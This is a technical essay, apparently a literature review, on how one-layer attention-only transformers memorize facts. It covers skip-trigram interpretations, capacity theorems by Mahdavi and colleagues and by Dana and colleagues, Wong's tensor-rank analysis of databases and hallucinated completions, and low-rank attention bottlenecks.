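In a plain table, two copies of the same earlier token have twice the effect of one, but in a softmax head the effect of a second copy depends on the other scores. Many heads have a default position, often a special token at the start of the prompt, that they attend to when nothing else matches. Suppose this position has a score of 0 and a relevant token has a score of 10. One copy of the token then gets 99.995% of the attention, and a second copy adds practically nothing. If the value-output entry stays the same but the default position has a score of 5 and the token a score of 0, one copy gets 0.67%, two get 1.33% and ten get 6.3%, which is close to proportional.

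A table of three-token patterns also leaves out distance. A "keep" from a thousand tokens ago is weak evidence that "mind" will follow "in", so a good head would give a token a lower score the further back it lies. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2* finds that in six first-layer heads of the small version of GPT-2, attention to earlier tokens decays exponentially over a span of about 50 tokens. Their combined output is roughly a record of which tokens occurred recently, without their order.

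A model could use such a record to identify the kind of text it is processing. For example, "return", "yield" and runs of indentation suggest Python code, and a head could respond to any of them by making tokens common in code more likely. A large set of skip-trigrams can describe this, but the effect may level off once enough of these tokens are present, whereas a plain table would keep adding each token's contribution.

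Some heads also depend much less on the current token than the skip-trigram form suggests. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that attend mainly by relative position, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it. A head that always attended to the previous token would in effect hold a table of pairs, relating the previous token to the next one and skipping the current token. Information about the previous token helps when the current token is a fragment such as "'t", where it matters whether "can" or "don" came before.

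### Competing entries, or no table at all

Chris Olah, a co-author of Elhage and colleagues' paper, welcomed the four-string example but drew a different conclusion from it. He describes the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. In his view, a skip-trigram is a pair of entries, one in the query-key table and one in the value-output table, and the query-key entry determines how well the pattern competes for attention. He had known that skip-trigrams compete, but hadn't realized that competition could produce this behaviour.

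Olah's analogy is protein binding. Each protein has some affinity for others, and one with a high affinity can block another from binding. A table of affinities is still correct, but predicting what happens in a mixture requires comparing its entries. Olah adds that the phrase "independent skip-trigram models" in the original paper meant that the heads are independent of one another, not that the patterns within a head are.

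Both sides accept that the direct path is a bigram table, that a head has two token-by-token tables, and that softmax makes the entries compete. They disagree about whether this amounts to reading the model from its weights. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to that of a large database, where a person can know what a query means without keeping all the entries in mind. The other side objects that understanding a weight requires being able to say what it does without consulting the others. C's score of 0 in head 1 fails this test because its effect depends on A's score of −10 and B's score of 10. Adding 7 to every score in the row for Q would not change the head's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that scores for different current tokens aren't comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalize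 them.

The objection seems to me stronger about capacity, because Olah's version is exact only if it includes softmax. It then consists of two tables and a rule for competition, rather than a list of three-token patterns with fixed effects, so counting such patterns doesn't measure what the layer can do.

Another disagreement is about which inputs a description has to cover. Whether competition matters depends on which tokens occur together. If B never appeared in the same prompt as C, the skip-trigram "C ... Q, then T" would be enough to describe head 1. Critics of the skip-trigram reading therefore want to study models together with the text they process, and doubt that anyone can understand the weights alone. In an informal test, bigrams and skip-trigrams described trained language models only moderately well.

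Olah also uses data, but he prefers descriptions that hold for any input, because he mainly wants to know whether a model will be safe in situations unlike its training. A list of which proteins block which others in practice may be shorter than a table of affinities, but it can fail for a new mixture. He once studied how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions, and he began to find a promising explanation. It failed when he returned to the full range of training text, where the components he had identified were often mostly doing other things.

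Even so, he grants that one can't tell from the weights alone that "keep ... in bay" is an error, because it is an entry like any other and recognizing it as wrong requires knowing English. He suggests starting from the full table, then using the tokens that occur together in some body of text to work out which patterns block which. That would give the simpler description for ordinary text while keeping the exact one for unusual prompts.

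## How many random facts an attention-only model memorizes

To measure the capacity of an attention layer directly, researchers train a model on a table of random answers and count how many entries it gets right beyond those expected from guessing. Counting patterns doesn't give this capacity. Theorists have proved that a layer of a given size can always store at least a certain number of entries, whatever the answers are. Trained models store more than this guaranteed minimum.

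### A guarantee that depends on the length of the prompt

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, study one attention layer that receives n context vectors of length d and a query vector. For each of T examples, it has to return a prescribed output. They prove that a layer with H heads can do this for any outputs at all if

T ≤ H(min(n, d_h) − 1) + 1

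where d_h is the length of the queries and keys. If the prompt has at least d_h vectors, the limit is H(d_h − 1) + 1, so 20 heads of dimension 10 can memorize 181 examples.

The theorem holds under three conditions. The context length must be smaller than the dimension of the vectors (n < d). Within each example, the context vectors must be linearly independent, which means none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Any n query vectors taken from different examples must also be linearly independent.

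The proof assigns each head its own share of the examples. On that share, the head's query-key weights can produce any attention weights the proof needs. On all other examples, a very large extra term in the scores pushes nearly all the attention onto one token, so adjusting the head for its own share doesn't change its output on the others. Each head therefore blends tokens for a few examples and does a hard look-up for the rest. The "− 1" arises because n attention weights must add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them are free. If the context is a single vector shared by all examples, each head gives the same output for every example, and the layer can memorize only one example however many heads it has.

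These conditions suit images better than text. With two-token prompts, the guarantee shrinks to H + 1 examples, or 21 for 20 heads, regardless of the head dimension. It also requires every prompt to end in a different token, because identical query vectors are linearly dependent. The table of all pairs of 50 tokens doesn't meet this requirement, since each token ends 50 prompts. Mahdavi and colleagues give a weaker bound for such cases, which guarantees only one example for this table.

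They also checked the conditions on GPT-2. In the trained model, the embeddings violate the condition on queries, and the output of the first layer violates the condition on context vectors. The context can also be longer than the vectors, since GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens and its vectors have length 768.

In a test that met the theorem's conditions, Mahdavi and colleagues trained attention layers on random examples, each with 32 context vectors of length 64 and one of 100 possible labels. Layers with four heads perfectly memorized about 550 examples, and layers with eight heads about 1,300. The theorem guarantees 125 for four heads and 249 for eight.

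This gap can exist even though the bound is tight in one sense. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that when all the examples share the same context, as they did in the test, no choice of query-key weights yields more than H(n − 1) + 1 linearly independent outputs. A layer needs that independence to match arbitrary real numbers exactly, but to name the right label out of 100, it only has to give that label the highest score. The proof also takes the attention weights as fixed before the answers are given, while training can adjust the weights to fit the answers.

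### A guarantee for prompts of any length

Dana and colleagues removed the conditions on the input by moving to language models, where the model is free to choose the embeddings of its tokens. They prove that a one-layer attention-only model can memorize

H·d_h + d

associations at any prompt length, where d is the length of the embeddings and d_h can't exceed d.

The proof starts by choosing a target vector for each input sequence that the unembedding turns into the right next token. It then collects the numbers available for each sequence before the output weights act into a column. Each of the H heads supplies d_h numbers, and the running vector, which bypasses the heads, supplies d more, so each column has H·d_h + d entries. The output weights W_O must map every column to its target, which gives a system of linear equations in the entries of W_O.

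Such a system has a solution for any targets if the columns are linearly independent. Suppose two sequences have columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) and targets 5 and −5. Output weights of 5 and −10 produce both targets. With these weights, a third sequence with column (1, 0.5) would get 0, whatever its target. Two numbers per sequence can therefore fit two arbitrary facts, and H·d_h + d numbers can fit H·d_h + d facts.

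The last step is to show that the heads can make the columns independent. If they couldn't, some fixed linear relation would hold among a head's outputs for all the sequences, whatever its query-key weights were. Softmax is built from exponentials, so this relation would become a sum of exponential functions of those weights. Exponentials that grow at different rates can't cancel everywhere, so all their coefficients must be zero, which makes the relation trivial. Each new head can therefore add independent directions until there are enough for all the sequences.

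The proof uses embeddings whose numbers satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, which keeps the growth rates distinct. No computer can store such numbers exactly. Close approximations would also work, since a small enough change can't destroy independence, but the proof doesn't include a bound on how close they must be. The theorem therefore gives a result for facts per weight but doesn't establish the number of bits per weight.

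The last d associations also seem less certain than the rest. The vector that bypasses the heads contains only the last token and its position. If all the sequences to be memorized end in the same token, this vector is the same for all of them and adds at most one independent direction. The problem doesn't arise in a table with many different last tokens.

Dana and colleagues also note that query-key weights of rank 1 are enough, so each query and key in a head could be a single number. In this construction, the query-key weights only have to make the sequences distinguishable, and the output weights store the facts.

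### Twenty heads and the 50-token table

For the 50-token table, take 20 heads with d = d_h = 10. The model has

d(S + 2N + 4H·d_h) = 10 × (2 + 100 + 800) = 9,020

parameters, where S is the length of the prompt and N the size of the vocabulary. The heads account for 8,000 of them. The theorem guarantees 20 × 10 + 10 = 210 associations out of 2,500, or 8.4%. Lucky guesses on the remaining entries raise the expected accuracy to

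1/50 + (49/50) × 210/2,500 ≈ 10.2%

At 5.64 bits per answer, the 210 associations amount to about 1,185 bits, or 0.13 bits per parameter. The whole table contains about 14,100 bits. Storing it would take an average of 1.56 bits per parameter, far below the 16 bits that an ordinary number occupies.

The guarantee is so loose because the proof places each output vector exactly, although a correct answer only requires the right token's logit to exceed the 49 others. Each of the 210 sequences has a target of 10 numbers, which makes 2,100 equations. To solve them, the proof uses all 2,000 entries in the output weights and another 100 from the bypass, which it treats as one more head. The other three matrices in each head hardly contribute to the guarantee.

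Guaranteeing all 2,500 entries would take 249 heads and about 100,600 parameters. With d = d_h = 2, the guarantee requires 1,249 heads but only about 20,200 parameters, since each association then takes 8 parameters instead of 40. In experiments by Dana and colleagues, setting the head dimension to its largest useful value, d_h = d, made the best use of parameters at a given d, whereas the theorem, taken literally, would favour a very large number of tiny heads. Accuracy also rose much faster with the number of heads than the guarantee does.

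The guarantee is nearly right in one small case. With 10 tokens and vectors of length 2, the trained models gained about 1.3 times as many associations per additional head as the theorem promises. (The paper gives the head dimension as 2 in one place and 5 in another, but the theorem covers only 2.)

### Memorizing probabilities instead of single answers

Text rarely has only one correct continuation. Dana and colleagues give the example "Arnold Schwarzenegger was a", which could reasonably continue with "actor", "writer" or "bodybuilder". They therefore define a second task, in which the model must reproduce a whole probability distribution for each input. They measure error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives too little probability to tokens that do occur. It differs only by a constant from the loss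 that language models minimize in training.

However many heads the model has, its unembedding computes N logits from only d numbers, which limits the distributions it can produce. With d = 1 and three tokens, the logits are x times three fixed numbers, and only x depends on the input. If the model can give the three tokens probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 for one input, it can give 16:4:1 or 1:1:1 for another, but never 4:1:1. The model can reproduce every possible set of distributions only if d is at least N − 1, so the 50-token vocabulary requires vectors of length at least 49. The same limit applies to models with MLP layers and to models with many layers.

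This limit doesn't apply to single answers because they only require the right token's logit to be the largest, and two dimensions are enough for that. The model can then scale up all the logits to bring that token's probability arbitrarily close to 1.

For full distributions, Dana and colleagues therefore compare the attention layer's error with the lowest error any model with the same d could achieve. If H·d_h + d is at least the number of sequences, and no next token has a probability of exactly zero, the layer comes arbitrarily close to that minimum. A smaller layer can store the most likely sequences and leave out the rest. If the omitted sequences have a total probability of ε, the additional error is at most C·ε times the size of the best model's logits, where C is a constant. This helps with text, where a few sequences are very common, but does little for the 50-token table, where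 all pairs are equally likely and omitting 1% of the probability saves only 25 entries. Dana and colleagues add that C is hard to control, so the theorem doesn't give the rate at which a layer that is too small gets worse.

They do have an explicit bound for targets that are almost a look-up table, in which each input has one answer with a probability close to 1. The idea is to give every token a vector that is nearly perpendicular to all the others and to output a multiple of the right token's vector. The leftover overlap between vectors is at most

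C = √(32 ln(N + 1) / d)

(a different C from the one above). In its simpler form, the bound on the KL divergence is

(1 − p) × ln((N − 1) / (e^E − 1)) × (1 + 4C) / (1 − 2C)

where p is the average probability of the right answer and E is the average entropy of the target distributions, that is, their remaining uncertainty. The bound goes to zero as the target approaches a perfect table.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of length 12,288, as in GPT-3, the bound on the divergence is about 0.32 if the right answer always has a probability of 99% and the other tokens share the rest equally. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of about 10.7. So a vector much shorter than the vocabulary can express a noisy table fairly well.

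However, the bound applies only if C is below 1/2, which requires d to exceed 128 ln(N + 1). For 50,000 tokens, that is about 1,385, more than the 768 dimensions of the small GPT-2. For 50 tokens, it is about 504, which makes the bound useless because 49 dimensions are enough for every distribution. The bound also covers only the final step from vector to logits. The attention layer still needs enough capacity to distinguish the inputs and produce the right vector for each.

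### What the trained models stored

Dana and colleagues trained one-layer models on the 50-token table and measured how accuracy grew with size. Each data point is the average of five runs with different random seeds. They later repeated some measurements with 200 tokens and d = 50, and with five layers instead of one.

| What they varied | What they held fixed | Growth, one layer, 50 tokens | Growth in the larger models |
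|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | d = d_h = 10 | Linear | Linear with 200 tokens and with five layers |
| Head dimension | 20 heads, d = 10 | Quadratic | Linear with 200 tokens, quadratic with five layers |
| Embedding length | 20 heads, d_h = 10 | Roughly linear up to d = d_h, then flatter | Not measured |
| d and d_h together | d = d_h | Accuracy gained per head grows between quadratically and cubically | Not measured |

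The number of facts the model memorizes grows linearly with the number of heads, so doubling the heads roughly doubles the facts, much as doubling the rows of a table does. This agrees with both theorems and appeared in every version of the experiment. Mahdavi and colleagues also found linear growth with random vectors, where a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation until accuracy levelled off.

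Growth in the head dimension is harder to interpret. H and d_h play the same role in the theorem because they enter through their product. In the small models, however, doubling the head dimension increased the number of stored facts about fourfold, apart from a constant. Column length in the linear system can't explain the difference, since doubling either H or d_h doubles it. Dana and colleagues conclude that the additional growth seems to come from the attention patterns, which become more flexible as the rank of the query-key weights rises.

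The experiment can't confirm this, because it lengthened queries, keys and values at the same time. Mahdavi and colleagues come closer to separating them, since their d_h is the length of the queries and keys only. Memorization rose with d_h until d_h equalled the number of context vectors, n, and then levelled off. All their examples had the same n keys, so the table of scores for all examples has a rank of at most n, and making queries and keys longer than n doesn't make the attention patterns more flexible. Memorization stopped growing exactly where this flexibility did, as one would expect if memorization depends on those patterns.

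With pairs of tokens, the same ceiling is much higher. A head's pattern for one prompt is a single number, the share of attention on the first token, which is determined by the difference between the two scores. Over all 2,500 prompts, these differences form a 50 × 50 table with a rank of at most d_h + 1. Longer queries and keys can add flexibility until d_h reaches d.

But flexibility alone doesn't predict quadratic growth in the number of facts. A d × d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom. With d = 10, the query-key weights of one head have 19 degrees of freedom at a head dimension of 1 and 100 at a head dimension of 10, so a tenfold increase in head dimension gives only about a fivefold increase in degrees of freedom. The value-output weights follow the same formula. For the number of facts to grow quadratically, each degree of freedom would have to store more facts as the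 head dimension grows. This can happen while a model is well below its capacity, but it can't continue indefinitely.

In the larger model, with 200 tokens, the number of memorized facts did not grow quadratically with head dimension. Dana and colleagues suggest that training difficulties in low dimensions may have made the small models' growth look quadratic. Training may also have limited the larger model. The paper describes one procedure for all models, with 65,536 training examples. If the 200-token model was trained this way, about a fifth of its 40,000 pairs never appeared in the training data. In *Transformer Attentional Memory*, the notes published with the code, leodana2000 reports linear growth in both the number of heads and the head dimension. The evidence for linear growth in the number of heads is solid, but the evidence for quadratic growth in head dimension comes from small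 models with head dimensions of up to 10.

### What the attention patterns look like

A model with three-dimensional vectors, a vocabulary of 5 tokens, two-token prompts, and 3 heads of dimension 3 is small enough to draw. If layer normalization (the rescaling step) comes directly after the embedding, every token vector lies on a circle. Each prompt is then a pair of angles, so all possible prompts fit on a square whose opposite edges join up. The 25 real prompts form a grid of points on this square, and the colour at any point on the square shows which answer the model would give there.

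In the trained model, the coloured regions have winding borders, mostly because of the attention patterns. For each head, the score difference between the two tokens is a sum of sine and cosine waves over the square. Where this difference is zero, the head switches from attending mainly to the first token to attending mainly to the second. With hard attention the switch would be a sharp line, but softmax blurs it. A head of dimension 1 can combine 7 waves using 5 free numbers, and a head of dimension 3 can combine 11 waves using 9. These counts of free numbers equal r(2d − r) for d = 3, with r = 1 and r = 3.

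On either side of the line, the head does look something up, returning approximately the value of one token. The sum of the three heads contains the switching lines of all three. The unembedding then divides the space of possible outputs into one cell per answer, and training arranges the lines and cells so that as many of the 25 points as possible land in the right cell. But the borders between the final answers don't follow the switching lines in any simple way.

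Such a model would be easier to compare with a table if each head stored its own entries. The proof by Mahdavi and colleagues works this way, and their trained models somewhat resemble it. In most cases a head put more than 99% of its attention on one token, while almost every example had at least one head that spread its attention. The drawn model shows no such division of entries among its heads. The heads do badly when used alone, and the answers they get right separately don't add up to those the whole model gets right. Overall accuracy is highest when the heads contribute about equally. Some answers depend mostly on one head, others need two heads working together, and often there is no recognizable pattern.

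Another way to divide the facts among the heads is to train the first head alone, freeze it, train the second to improve on the result, and so on. The model then memorizes less than one whose heads train together. With 3 heads of dimension 3, the theorem guarantees only 12 of the 25 associations, so the model has no capacity to waste on dividing the facts neatly. A larger model could store a separate set of facts in each head, but ordinary training doesn't reward it for doing so.

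### Attention against an MLP of the same size

To find out whether attention or an MLP memorizes better, Dana and colleagues compared two kinds of model with equal numbers of parameters. One was attention-only, with d = d_h. The other had a single attention head, which it needs to combine the two tokens, followed by an MLP layer of varying width. The attention-only model memorized more, and its accuracy grew linearly with the number of parameters, unlike the MLP model's.

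Dana and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention memorizes worse than an MLP if optimization problems are set aside. They say the MLP is harder to train and had not reached its best performance when the attention-only model had finished learning. Training was short, at about 4,000 updates, while Mahdavi and colleagues used 300,000 in their more difficult runs. For the 200-token and five-layer versions, Dana and colleagues say the MLP model scales better but still has trouble with optimization. In the notes on the code, leodana2000 instead calls the main comparison a tie, but cautions that the result may depend on the training procedure. A longer training run would be the obvious way to settle this, and later tests from 2026 on a similar task found that the MLP was by far the most important component.

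Theoretical results are mixed. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that, under their conditions on the input, an attention layer can memorize at least as many examples, up to a constant factor, as a two-layer network with a similar number of parameters. That network has the same form as an MLP layer in the original transformer. Dana and colleagues, however, cite a 2023 result by Kim and colleagues for deep, narrow transformers that combine attention with MLP layers. Not counting the embeddings, these transformers need only about √(T ln T) parameters to memorize T associations, whereas the attention-only construction needs a number proportional to T.

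For the 2,500-entry table, √(T ln T) is about 140. The table contains about 14,100 bits, so if the constant factor were 1, each of the 140 parameters would have to hold about 100 bits. The deep transformer uses fewer parameters by making each one more precise, and at 16 bits per parameter most of that reduction would disappear.

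## Facts as a database: which weights do the storing

Counting entries works for a table of random answers, but facts in a real database tend to follow patterns. For instance, many people live in the country where they were born, and a model that picks up this pattern has less to memorize. Wong therefore measures both the database and the attention layer by rank, and can then also ask which of the layer's weights add to its rank.

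### A database as a three-way tensor

Wong's example contains eight facts, each with a subject, a predicate and an object:

| Subject | born_in | lives_in | currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | Singapore | Malaysia | |
| Bernard | Singapore | Singapore | |
| Colin | Malaysia | Malaysia | |
| Malaysia | | | Ringgit |
| Singapore | | | Dollar |

The corresponding tensor has 5 × 3 × 4 cells, one for each combination of subject, predicate and object. A cell contains 1 if the combination is a fact and 0 if it isn't, so eight of the 60 cells contain a 1.

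In the simplest kind of tensor, each subject, predicate and object has a number, and every cell is the product of its three numbers. The rank of a block is the smallest number of these simple tensors that add up to it. A single fact is a simple tensor, so eight facts have a rank of at most 8. Wong proves a tighter bound, which is the number of different objects that occur with each predicate, summed over all predicates. Here each predicate has two objects, so the rank is at most 6. Counting by subject also gives 6, and when the two counts differ, the smaller one is the bound.

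The true rank is 5, because born_in and lives_in differ only for Astrid. Two simple tensors fill in the birthplaces for both predicates at once. A third corrects Astrid's residence by adding 1 to Malaysia and subtracting 1 from Singapore, and two more store the currencies. Four simple tensors would not be enough, because the five subjects' entries are linearly independent.

Even approximating the rank of a large tensor is computationally hard, so Wong uses the bound instead. For a random table of all 2,500 pairs of 50 tokens, the bound is about 1,590. It is lower than the number of entries because 50 random answers include only about 32 different tokens. The number of facts in Wong's random databases is about 1.8 times the bound.

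### Building the tensor of a layer

With prompts of only two tokens, a subject k and a predicate q, the logit formula for one-layer attention-only models becomes simpler. If head h gives the subject a share α_h of its attention, the logit of object v is

L[k, q, v] = M_EU[q, v] + Σ_h (α_h M_VO[k, v] + (1 − α_h) M_VO[q, v])

where each head has its own M_VO, and α_h depends on k and q. Computing this for every combination gives a block of the same shape as the database.

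Wong assembles the block in three steps. The first is to stack copies of a head's value-output matrix, one slice for each predicate. The second is to make another block from the attention shares for each subject-predicate pair and multiply the two blocks slice by slice. The third is to add up the heads and the direct path, which doesn't depend on the subject.

The value-output weights act linearly, as in the thought experiment with frozen attention. The query-key weights act "more like a look-up table", in Wong's words. This table is fixed, and its entries are scores rather than answers. For each prompt, the head takes two cells of M_QK, the scores of the subject and the predicate, and softmax turns them into shares of attention. Because of the softmax, a low-rank M_QK can produce a block of shares with a much higher rank.

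### Six facts from a head that reads everything equally

Wong shows how one head can store the birthplaces and residences. All entries of its M_QK are 1, so it always gives half its attention to the subject and half to the predicate. Its value-output matrix is

| Token read | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

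Each prompt's logits are the average of two rows:

| Prompt | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid born_in | 0 | 1 |
| Bernard born_in | 0 | 3 |
| Colin born_in | 2 | 1 |
| Astrid lives_in | 1 | 0 |
| Bernard lives_in | 1 | 2 |
| Colin lives_in | 3 | 0 |

The higher logit is right in all six cases. The value-output matrix has only two columns, so its rank is 2, but the block of logits has rank 3. The born_in half of that block has rank 2, and the lives_in half is the same except that every row is 1 higher for Malaysia and 1 lower for Singapore, which takes one more simple tensor. The block of attention shares has rank 4, although M_QK has rank 1 and could also be all zeros.

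This head stores six facts without selecting anything from its context table. It always attends equally to both tokens, then adds a contribution for the person to a smaller one for the predicate to produce the answer. Astrid's row is empty, so the answer for Astrid depends only on the predicate.

Equal attention stops working if we change Bernard's facts so that he was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore, the reverse of Astrid. Singapore's lead for "Astrid born_in" plus its lead for "Bernard lives_in" always equals the sum of its leads for the other two prompts, but the first sum has to be positive and the second negative. Unequal attention can store these facts. If both names favour Singapore by 1, both predicates favour Malaysia by 1, and the head gives the name 90% of its attention when the answer is Singapore and 10% when it is Malaysia, the right country always leads by 0.8. Astrid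 and Bernard then have identical value-output rows, so only the query-key weights distinguish their facts. Wong's conclusion that the value-output weights do the storing is therefore a tendency, with exceptions when there are few possible answers.

### What is proved about the rank

Wong proves the upper bound

rank(L) ≤ d_model + H · d_vo · (number of predicates)

where d_model is the length of the running vector, H the number of heads, and d_vo the value dimension, that is, the length of a head's value vectors. For any one predicate, a head's logits form a matrix product that includes M_VO, so their rank can't exceed d_vo. The direct path adds at most d_model.

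As a lower estimate, Wong proposes

d_model + H · d_vo

This expression estimates a rank here, whereas in Dana and colleagues' theorem it gives a guaranteed number of facts. Wong assumes that every head contributes to at least one predicate, and that training makes the patterns in the heads and the direct path overlap as little as possible. Wong considers both assumptions reasonable but doesn't prove them. The estimate can also be too high when there are few predicates. The direct path has one row per predicate, so with three predicates it adds at most 3 to the rank, even if the vectors have 512 numbers.

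The two formulas can give very different values. For four heads with d_vo = d_model = 6 and ten predicates, the estimate is 30 and the upper bound is 246. Neither formula contains the query-key dimension. Wong's working hypothesis is that a layer can memorize a database if the layer's rank is at least as high as the database's, but a sufficient rank doesn't guarantee that the layer can form the database's particular tensor. On the other hand, the layer doesn't need to reproduce the tensor's zeros and ones exactly, since only the highest logit counts.

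### Results for 3,947 pairings

To test the estimate, Wong generated 548 random databases with up to 200 facts, and 364 attention layers with one to four heads and vectors of length 6 or less. From these, Wong drew 3,947 random pairings and trained each layer on its database for up to 2,000 passes through the data. The accuracy on those same facts depended strongly on what counted as a right answer:

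| Requirement for the right object | Database rank a layer could memorize, relative to its own |
|---|---|
| Highest logit (argmax) | Up to about 8 times |
| Probability of at least 50% | Almost the same as argmax |
| At least 75% | About 3 to 4 times |
| At least 95% | About 1 to 2 times |
| At least 99% | Less than 1 |

Under argmax, layers with a rank of up to 10 memorized databases with a rank of 80. But the layer ranks are unproved estimates, and the database ranks are upper bounds. If some layers have a higher rank than estimated, or some databases have a lower one, the true ratio of database rank to layer rank is smaller than 8.

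The confidence thresholds don't measure pure capacity either, because scaling up all the logits brings the top-ranked object's probability close to 1 without changing the ranking. Any layer that passes under argmax could then pass at 99% with larger weights, if numerical precision allows. The falling ratios partly reflect how far training had raised the right object's logit above the others, and Wong mentions that 99% might just require more training.

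A larger value dimension raised accuracy more than a larger query-key dimension. The heads have 2 · H · d_model · (d_vo + d_qk) parameters, so one can lengthen the values and shorten the queries and keys without changing the total. When Wong did so, accuracy at the 95% threshold rose. The estimate doesn't explain all the results. With a small value dimension, longer queries and keys also raised accuracy, as one might expect if query-key weights can store some facts. With a larger value dimension, they stopped helping and began to lower accuracy.

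Larger models show a similar asymmetry between keys and values. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced half of the key heads in Llama 3.1 8B with linear reconstructions, which lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by 1.97 percentage points. Doing the same to the value heads lowered it by 4.30 points. *More Value per Key* (2026) trained variants of a 360-million-parameter model from scratch and found that one key head with eight value heads nearly matched eight of each. One key head of dimension 64 reached 42.7% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for two of dimension 32, so sharing keys between heads seems safer than shortening them. Studies disagree on how well values compress, and *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) concludes that this depends on the model and the method.

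These tests measure general performance rather than stored facts. Wong's prompts also give a head only two tokens to choose from. When a context has many candidates, the query-key dimension limits how reliably a head can select the right ones. Adler treats this constraint separately from storage.

### The blank cells of the database

A plain table can leave a cell empty, so looking up where Malaysia was born returns nothing, whereas a language model always gives every token some probability. The usual test includes no such questions, which makes the task easier. For example, Wong's database of five pairs with a single object has rank 5 if the blank cells must stay blank, but only rank 1 otherwise.

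Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, counted the new triples that small attention layers produced, meaning those that were not in the training data but to which the model gave at least 95% confidence. In layers with four heads of dimension 2, trained on 400 random sets of triples, the new triples outnumbered the training triples by 5 to 20 times. In a second test, with 165 models trained on the same 29 triples, smaller models produced more new triples, as one would expect if a lower rank forces cells to share patterns. Even the larger models produced more than ten times as many new triples as they had learned from the data.

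Some of these inventions are useful. A model might complete the ungrammatical "mouse eat" with "cheese", which few users would mind. But the same mechanism can also make it claim that two unrelated people are siblings, and the training data doesn't distinguish the two cases unless it includes counterexamples. Wong suggests adding some examples whose answer is a special "unsupported" token.

Much of the information in a look-up table is about which cells are blank. The 29 triples use a vocabulary of 44 tokens, so their answers take 29 × log₂ 44, or about 158 bits. Specifying which 29 of the 1,936 possible pairs have an answer takes about 214 more. A layer that only has to get the 29 answers right therefore needs less than half the information in a table that also records which pairs have no answer.

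### How a circle of points beats rank

Argmax can make a low-rank matrix act like a high-rank table. Wong proves this by spacing the n possible answers evenly around a circle of radius 1 and placing each input at the same point as its right answer. An answer's score for an input is the dot product of their two points, which equals cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The points are two-dimensional, so the matrix of scores has rank 2 for any n. The right answer scores 1 and all others score less, so argmax gets all n entries right.

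Every token on the circle can get the highest score because every point on a circle sticks out in some direction. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, explain that a token can never get the highest score if its vector lies inside the shape spanned by the others, like a point in the middle of a triangle. They searched 150 public models for such tokens and found them in only 13, all translation models. The affected tokens were mostly rare.

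The price of the construction is the small lead of the winner over its neighbours, which is

1 − cos(2π/n) ≈ 2π²/n²

With 16 points, the right answer's score leads the next highest by about 0.076. A rank-2 matrix can then replace a 16-entry table, a ratio of 8, so the argmax result in Wong's experiment doesn't require extreme precision. With 1,000 points, the lead shrinks to about 0.00002. If the scores are 16-bit floating-point numbers with 11 significant bits, the values just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, and neighbours start to tie between 200 and 300 points. To give the right answer a probability of 95% with 1,000 points, the model would also have to multiply the scores by about 184,000. Wong calls the construction somewhat artificial for this reason.

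More dimensions allow a larger lead. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit for search engines that rank documents by the dot product of vectors of length 1. If each of n documents must be able to win by at least 2γ, then

n ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where d is the number of dimensions. Taking logarithms shows that with a lead of 0.2, each dimension can distinguish at most about 3.5 bits' worth of answers. With a lead of 0.00002, the limit rises to about 16.6 bits. Weller and colleagues note that low-dimensional constructions with no required lead need infinite precision in general.

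### Does attention exceed a table?

On the circle, each input's angle must identify one of n points, which takes log₂ n bits. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 answers, that is about 10 bits per input and 10,000 bits in all, the same as the plain table. The rank is only 2 because rank doesn't measure how many digits the angles need.

The same accounting applies to the trained layers. By Wong's average ratio, a database with a rank bound of 80 has about 144 facts, which take about 810 bits if there are 50 possible objects. A layer with an estimated rank of 10 could have vectors of length 4 and three heads of dimension 2. The heads would contain 96 numbers, and the embedding and unembedding of a 50-token vocabulary would contain another 400. The layer would have to store about 1.6 bits per number, which is well within what ordinary numbers can hold. The database's rank bound is 8 times the layer's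 estimated rank, but the layer would still store no more bits than a table of the same size could.

Most of the numbers in this layer are outside the heads, which complicates the question of where the facts are. Since M_VO includes the embedding and unembedding, a fact that appears in it may really be in a token's embedding. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, construct an extreme case. Each subject's embedding is a stack of codes for all its answers, one per relation (their word for a predicate). Each relation has its own head, which only has to copy out the right code. With N subjects and R relations, the vectors need a length of

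6R log N + 6 log R + 1

and the layer answers every question correctly without an MLP.

For a million subjects and ten relations, this is about 1,217 numbers per vector, taking logarithms to base 2. The logits for each relation have a rank of at most 1,217, so the whole block has a rank of at most about 12,200. The database has a rank of at least a million, because in this task no two subjects share an answer for the same relation. The layer therefore represents the database with less than 1/80 of its rank, but it needs much more storage than the table, since each subject's ten answers take about 199 bits and its embedding uses 1,217 numbers to hold them.

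## How many "who attends to whom" relations a layer can hold

Longer queries and keys made little difference in Wong's two-token prompts, but they matter more when a head has to pick the right token out of many.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) raised the problem by questioning the usual practice of keeping an attention layer's size fixed, so that doubling the number of heads halves the head dimension. If the head dimension is at least the number of tokens in a prompt and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for any pattern of positive attention weights, some choice of weights produces it. With a smaller head dimension, some patterns are impossible. In the paper's example, two tokens have the single numbers 1 and 0 as their vectors. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights are, so all its scores are equal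 and it has to split its attention evenly.

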